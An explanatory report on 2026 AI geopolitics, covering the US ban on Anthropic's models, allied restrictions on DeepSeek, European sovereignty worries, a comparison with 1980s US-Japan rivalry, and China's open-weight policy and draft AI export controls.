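Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the ban on itself. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear-mongering" and wrote, "One reaps what one sows." *The Munition in Every Press Release*, a Substack commentary, argues more carefully that the Commerce Department was using a legal power in a new way, so it needed to show that the models were unusually dangerous, and Anthropic had been describing them that way for years.

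The main evidence is a Financial Times word count, republished in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). About five in every 1,000 words that Anthropic or Amodei published in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Sam Altman. Anthropic had used such language about twice as often in 2023, when nobody restricted its models. The count shows that Anthropic warns people more than OpenAI does, but it can't show that officials acted because of the warnings.

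Anthropic's actions are better evidence than the words it used. In April it kept Mythos from the public because the model was so good at hacking, which made it hard to argue in June that the model needed no special treatment. EFF, an American digital-rights group, says the company fed public anxiety in this way, but also that the models did not justify special controls.

Other explanations are possible. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since early 2026, when it labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses, so some people suspected a grudge. But within two weeks OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the government's request, even though it had issued far fewer warnings and was on better terms with the administration. This suggests officials were worried about what the newest models could do, though Anthropic's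 warnings may have contributed to that worry.

If the warnings did contribute, they worked much as securitization theory describes, but the result was unwelcome for Anthropic. It had said that the government should be able to block dangerous models through a transparent process set out in law. The government accepted that there was a danger but did not follow such a process.

### How allies judged DeepSeek

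Allied governments began restricting DeepSeek within days of R1's rise. Some relied on laws that apply to every company, and others relied on security rules that have so far mostly affected Chinese and Russian products.

| Government | Action in 2025 | Legal ground | Whom the rule covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Blocked DeepSeek from processing Italians' data (January) | EU privacy law | Any company serving people in the EU |
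| South Korea | Suspended new downloads of the app (February to April) | National privacy law | Any company serving South Koreans |
| Berlin's privacy regulator | Reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal (June) | EU rules on sending data abroad | Any company sending data out of the EU |
| Taiwan | Barred DeepSeek from public agencies (January and February) | Rules on products that endanger national cybersecurity | Mainly Chinese products in practice |
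| Australia | Removed DeepSeek from federal government devices (February) | Government security policy | Any supplier in principle |
| Czech Republic | Barred DeepSeek from state bodies (July) | Cybersecurity law | Any supplier in principle |

Italy's regulator asked DeepSeek what it did with personal data. The company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it, and the regulator blocked DeepSeek. The regulator had also blocked ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, for about four weeks in 2023.

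South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a Chinese company without their consent. DeepSeek changed its practices, and the app became available again after about two months. Under a ban based on nationality, changing its practices would not have allowed the company to return. Several South Korean ministries also blocked DeepSeek on their own computers, citing security.

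The rule that Berlin's regulator applied has led to a larger fine for an American company than for a Chinese one. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, mostly for transfers to China. American companies have had an easier way to transfer data since July 2023, when the European Commission decided that a new agreement with Washington protected Europeans' data well enough. China has no such agreement. The Commission's decision treats the two countries differently, but Europeans can challenge it in court, and at least one French legislator has.

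Taiwan was the most open about objecting to DeepSeek because it is Chinese. Its digital ministry cited both the product's Chinese origin and the risk of leaks. China claims Taiwan and threatens to take it by force, so Taiwanese officials have reason to suspect the motive behind the model even without testing it.

Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, called his government's approach country-agnostic. The government worried that DeepSeek collects a lot of data and might have to obey foreign government orders that conflict with Australian law. American law can also compel companies to hand over data stored abroad, but Australia has an agreement with Washington that regulates such demands. Australia had already banned TikTok from government devices, and it banned Russia's Kaspersky later that February. The policy may be neutral in form, but these cases all involved Chinese or Russian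 suppliers.

The Czech cybersecurity agency cited the Chinese state's power over DeepSeek, but exempted DeepSeek's open models if agencies ran them locally without contact with the company's servers. It recognized that the argument about data doesn't apply to a self-hosted model. None of the six measures stopped private companies from downloading the weights.

### Vance's warning and Europe's version of it

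A week after Australia's ban, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that dealing with authoritarian suppliers meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but his references to cheap surveillance cameras and 5G equipment left little doubt that he meant China. His warning combined the arguments about data and dependence. In the same speech, he offered the United States as the partner of choice and complained about European rules on American technology companies.

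Europeans can make the same argument about American technology without calling the United States authoritarian. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft's legal director in France to guarantee under oath that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval. The director said he couldn't, but added that it had never happened. A year later the shutdown of Fable 5 gave Europeans an example of the other half of Vance's warning. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology can find itself unplugged overnight (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

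Europe depends heavily on foreign technology. By EU figures that Nolan cites, over 80% of the technology Europeans use and 70% of their cloud computing come from outside the EU. Clemens Fuest, a German economist, puts Europe's share of global AI infrastructure at under 5%, compared with 75% for the United States.

European politicians worry about the United States because its interests have diverged from theirs, as the tariffs and the American demand for Greenland showed, and because it can act on those interests through its companies. Few of them think it is a dictatorship, and its institutions do offer more protection than Chinese ones. Members of both American parties demanded an explanation for the June order within a week, and access returned within three weeks. But the people who could demand answers were American legislators, while the British prime minister asked and got nothing.

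European companies also use the argument for their own ends. Mistral was reportedly seeking $3.5 billion from investors when the shutdown made it the obvious alternative. On June 3 the European Commission had proposed a "technological sovereignty" package, which aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Critics called the package weak because only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. Sandra Wachter, who teaches technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that talk of a race "plays into the hands of the people that are developing those technologies".

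Open weights are another way to avoid relying on a model that a foreign supplier can switch off. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay by a co-author of an index of national AI projects outside the United States and China, counts 50 government-backed efforts to build language models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 23 build at least partly on existing open-weight models. CFG, a European think tank, warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". The two dependencies aren't equal, because nobody can switch off a copy on a French server, though its owner still needs somebody to publish the next version. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights*, from October 2026, discusses what fewer open releases would mean for sovereignty. That same month, The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded from Beijing's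 draft export controls that China was showing it could stop the supply.

### Japan in the 1980s

Japan was a democracy that hosted tens of thousands of American troops. In the 1980s its companies overtook American ones in memory chips, and Washington began to treat Japanese purchases and sales as security questions.

In October 1986 the Japanese computer maker Fujitsu agreed to buy 80% of Fairchild Semiconductor, a struggling pioneer of the Californian chip industry. The commerce and defence secretaries objected that American weapons would come to depend on Japanese chips, and Fujitsu dropped the deal in March 1987. Officials had for years accepted Fairchild's existing foreign owner, Schlumberger, an oil-services group with French roots. France and Japan were both democratic allies, but Japan was the one beating American chipmakers.

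Within weeks, another scandal broke over Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company. It had breached Western export controls by selling the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. The machines' control computers came from Kongsberg, a state-owned arms maker in Norway, another ally. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Congress later penalised both companies, but Norway never drew comparable public anger. Trade rivalry with Japan is the most likely reason, though it may also have mattered that Kongsberg, unlike Toshiba, didn't sell household electronics.

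Toshiba Machine had broken export rules by selling to an enemy, the Soviet Union, so penalties would have been justified whatever the company's nationality. In the Fairchild case, officials were reacting to what Japanese ownership might lead to, just as they now react to what Chinese models might lead to.

In 1988 Congress responded to the Fairchild affair by giving the president power to block foreign takeovers on security grounds. President George H. W. Bush first used it in 1990, against a Chinese state company that had bought an American maker of aircraft parts. In January 2025 President Biden used it to stop Japan's Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel. Trump reversed that decision five months later, after winning the government a say in U.S. Steel's affairs.

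American alarm about Japan faded in the 1990s, when Japan's economy stalled and American chipmakers recovered. Japan's system of government hadn't changed, so the alarm rose and fell with the competition. Japan's democracy and its alliance with the United States may still have limited how far Washington went. Washington imposed tariffs and pressed Japan to buy more American chips, but it never tried to stop Japanese companies from obtaining chipmaking machines.

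## How has China responded?

Chinese companies have continued to publish strong models, and in October 2026 China's government proposed export controls on AI, partly on national-security grounds. Japan agreed to much of what Washington asked in the 1980s because it depended on the United States for its defence, a reason that does not apply to China.

### Openness and control in Chinese policy

China's government began supporting open source years before anyone published a large language model. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) traces the policy to the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015, which encouraged open and collaborative innovation. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 promoted open-source communities and wider sharing of software, hardware designs and data. In August 2025, the State Council called for "a thriving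 open-source ecosystem" in its plan for spreading AI through the economy.

Chinese officials also subsidise AI. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, and Beijing subsidises customers who pay to use existing models, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US Congress's advisory commission on China. These subsidies can help closed models as much as open ones.

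On July 17, 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a promise that Chinese companies would keep publishing their models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks they read too much into one line. Openness was the first of Xi's four principles, but the second was to "ensure security and controllability", and he ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. The wording about open source goes back to the 2017 AI plan, so Xi was repeating established policy. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

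The Chinese government could stop any Chinese company from publishing weights, so Webster infers that officials considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents using the models will change their minds, because the best models need hardware worth millions of dollars, their developers train political limits into the weights, and the authorities could probably trace anyone who used one to reach a large audience in China. He thinks officials might well act if open models made cyberattacks on Chinese interests more dangerous.

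### Strategy or necessity

The chairmen of the two House committees say Beijing deliberately releases models openly to make other countries dependent. Luong makes the milder claim that China's approach creates two feedback loops. In the first, free models attract developers, whose improvements attract more developers. In the second, cheap models spread through Chinese factories and logistics networks, which produce data for training better models.

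The first loop probably helps China less than Luong suggests, because self-hosted models send no data back to their developers and American companies can copy published improvements as easily as Chinese companies can. The second loop does not need foreign users. Luong describes China's approach as state-directed, but calls it "an open question" whether China chose openness or adapted to necessity.

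Chinese developers publish their models' weights in large part out of necessity. Meinhardt and colleagues describe two shocks that hit these developers within two months in 2022, first the American chip controls and then ChatGPT. The shortage of computing power persisted. Luong cites estimates that xAI used about 33 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Webster notes that a startup with few chips struggles to serve its customers while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, customers can run the model on somebody else's chips.

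Publishing its models also helps a company that foreigners do not know or trust. A German manufacturer that would never send its designs to a Beijing startup might run the startup's model on its own servers. Webster adds that other Chinese startups saw from DeepSeek's fame how an open release could attract investors and staff.

The order of events supports this commercial explanation. Beijing had endorsed open source by 2021, but Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, was still publicly arguing in 2024 that closed models were better, and Moonshot kept its main models closed until 2025. Both companies switched to open models after DeepSeek's success with R1. Li is unlikely to have argued against open models if the government had ordered companies to publish them.

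Officials may since have come to value the influence that open models bring. It is hard to tell from the companies' behaviour, because Chinese developers would start charging once their models became popular whether they were carrying out the second stage of a plan, as the House chairmen believe, or no longer needed the publicity. Mistral also gave away its first models and later kept some of its best ones closed, and few people suspected that the French government had planned this.

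### Developers around four American policy events

If American restrictions made open models more valuable to Chinese developers, those developers should have turned to open models when Washington tightened the rules. Jin and colleagues looked for this shift on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They counted forks, which are copies developers make of a project to build on it, in the weeks around the CHIPS Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and the further controls of December 2024.

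Weekly forks per language-model project rose by an average of 0.143 among developers classified as linked to China and by 0.012 among those classified as linked to the United States. The difference, about one extra fork per project every eight weeks, was largest around the export controls that directly limited access to computing power.

Jin and colleagues did not know where the developers were, so they assigned every fork made before 18:00 to China and every later one to the United States. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time. If the researchers kept it, the "Chinese" hours include the whole working day in India and most of Europe, as well as the morning in New York. Those 18 hours probably also contain more forks than the other six, so an equal percentage rise worldwide would have produced a larger absolute rise in the Chinese group. That alone is unlikely to explain a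 twelvefold difference, but it makes the size of the effect unreliable.

The timing causes problems too. The baseline for the October 2022 controls was the week before them, which overlapped with China's National Day holiday, so activity would have risen afterwards even without the controls. The researchers also compared language-model projects with other projects, which should remove much of the holiday's effect, but the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 do not include that correction. The release of DeepSeek's V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls gave developers another reason to copy such code.

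The design therefore does not support a causal claim, and Jin and colleagues write only that containment is "associated with" a more open Chinese ecosystem. A better test would use developers' actual locations and check whether forks also rose around dates when the US government took no action. Even then, the study would not explain companies' decisions to publish their weights, because forks only show what programmers copied.

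Two of the study's other results also have more than one possible explanation. Chinese researchers published more on ways to save computing power after 2022, but the study compares numbers of papers, so the increase may reflect the rapid growth of Chinese AI research in general. American patents almost never mention Qwen or DeepSeek, although researchers at American companies discuss both in their papers. Jin and colleagues suspect legal and political caution, but part of the reason may be that American patent applications usually stay secret for 18 months.

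### China's own export controls

In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had led discussions about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed. Officials also considered making the leak or theft of AI technology a national-security offence and limiting who could fund AI startups, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026). They had not made any decisions, and any limits on access might apply only to future models.

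Later that month the Financial Times reported that the ministry had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign downloads of their weights, while still letting foreigners use their services (OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarises the story). For foreigners, that would have turned open models into closed ones and made customers more dependent on Chinese companies.

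The proposal that the commerce and science ministries published on October 16 was much easier on open models. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The ban would cover AI that writes and alters malicious software by itself. It would also cover models trained on what the government classes as "core data", as Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposal also covers some methods for designing advanced AI chips.

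Foreigners could keep using even restricted models through an app or API, because China's Ministry of Commerce does not consider that exporting the technology. Installing a restricted model abroad would be an export, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). A company publishing a restricted technology as open source would get an automatic licence almost as soon as it filed the paperwork, and the rules would not apply to anything already public.

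According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), only a temporary requirement that companies register before exporting a listed technology took effect immediately, while the ministries took comments on the rest until November 15. Within a week, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to publish and license their technology abroad.

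The draft has much the same weakness as the American Diffusion Rule, because it would make publishing a restricted model to the whole world easier than installing it for one foreign customer. However, a Chinese company would still have to file before publishing, which gives officials a chance to stop it. The draft's lenient treatment of open source also counts against the idea that Beijing mainly wants dependent customers, since Beijing could have chosen the version that ended downloads and kept services.

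China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) said in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* that the revision of China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports was routine and not aimed at any country. The ministry warned that attackers could use malicious AI against defence systems and critical infrastructure, and pointed out that other major economies already control such exports. Its argument about malicious software passes the substitution test, since a criminal could use the technology from any country. The controls on chip design are easier to explain as protection for an industry.

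Beijing has also retaliated directly against American restrictions, though the clearest cases do not concern AI models. On September 29, 2025, Washington extended its export controls to subsidiaries of companies already subject to them. Ten days later, China announced controls on rare earths and battery materials that covered some goods made outside China. A ministry spokesman presented them partly as a response, and their terms resembled American rules, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). After Trump and Xi met at the end of October, both governments suspended these measures for a year.

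In August 2026 China tightened controls on exports of drone-related goods to the United States, penalised seven American companies and opened its first national-security investigation into imports, which covered printers and copiers. It was responding to American bans on foreign-made drones, routers and other equipment, and to a ban on imports from 43 Chinese companies over forced labour in Xinjiang. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), a briefing from a Japanese centre on trade controls, lists China's measures.

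### Does talk of a race create one?

Critics of race talk say it can create the rivalry it describes. The process would have four steps:

1. American officials suspect that China will use AI to gain a decisive advantage.
2. They restrict what Chinese companies can buy or use.
3. China restricts its own exports and tries harder to replace American technology.
4. American officials take China's response as proof that they were right to be suspicious.

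Chinese officials could follow the same steps, starting from suspicion of the United States.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the US-China race for decisive advantage through AI is largely a fiction, because there is little evidence that China's government is pursuing such an advantage. A decisive advantage would be permanent, so in a race for one, any delay for safety looks reckless. In an ordinary competition, a country that falls behind can catch up, so it has time to test its models and talk to its rival. Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that Americans who believe in the race will give up both testing and talks, and that China will then start racing too.

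The main objection to blaming American race talk for China's ambitions is that the ambitions are older. China's army began preparing for high-technology war after the United States defeated Iraq in 1991, and the 2017 AI plan, which included military aims, came before most American talk of an AI race. But the plan was itself a reaction to rivals, and its goal of leading an industry by 2030 is more modest than permanent superiority. China's earlier ambitions therefore do not show that it was in the race Ó hÉigeartaigh calls a fiction.

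The events of 2026 follow the four steps in order. In June Washington cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models. In July Reuters reported that Beijing was discussing limits on its own models, and in November the House chairmen cited such reports as evidence of a Chinese plan to create dependence. This sequence does not prove that one event caused the next. AsiaOne reports that Beijing was worried about the hacking abilities of models such as Mythos. Those abilities would have worried Beijing even if no American politician had mentioned a race.

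The evidence that American restrictions provoke Chinese ones is stronger than the evidence that American words do. China's rare-earth controls followed a specific American rule, and the ministry said so. The evidence on words alone is mostly anecdotes, such as the one Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai about the Action Plan. Words may still matter indirectly if they help officials win support for restrictions. But retaliation does not always lead to more retaliation, since the two governments suspended their measures within weeks in 2025.

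### The September summit

Talk of an AI race has not made cooperation between Washington and Beijing impossible. Xi's three-day visit to Washington in September 2026 ended with an agreement to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits in November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* for the Associated Press. The agreement came less than three weeks after American security agencies issued an advisory on Chinese distillation. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two countries had already agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

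These agreements are modest. Wu reported no major breakthroughs, and neither government announced a limit on its own chips, models or training. Governments often want a way to contact each other in a crisis because they are rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and both kept building nuclear weapons.

Trump had other reasons to be friendly. The leaders extended their trade truce by two months, China agreed to buy American coal, and the United States wanted more rare earths. The summit therefore shows that two governments can talk about AI accidents while their officials describe a race, at least when both want a trade deal. A harder test would be an agreement that might reduce one side's lead, such as letting the other side's experts test a model before its release.
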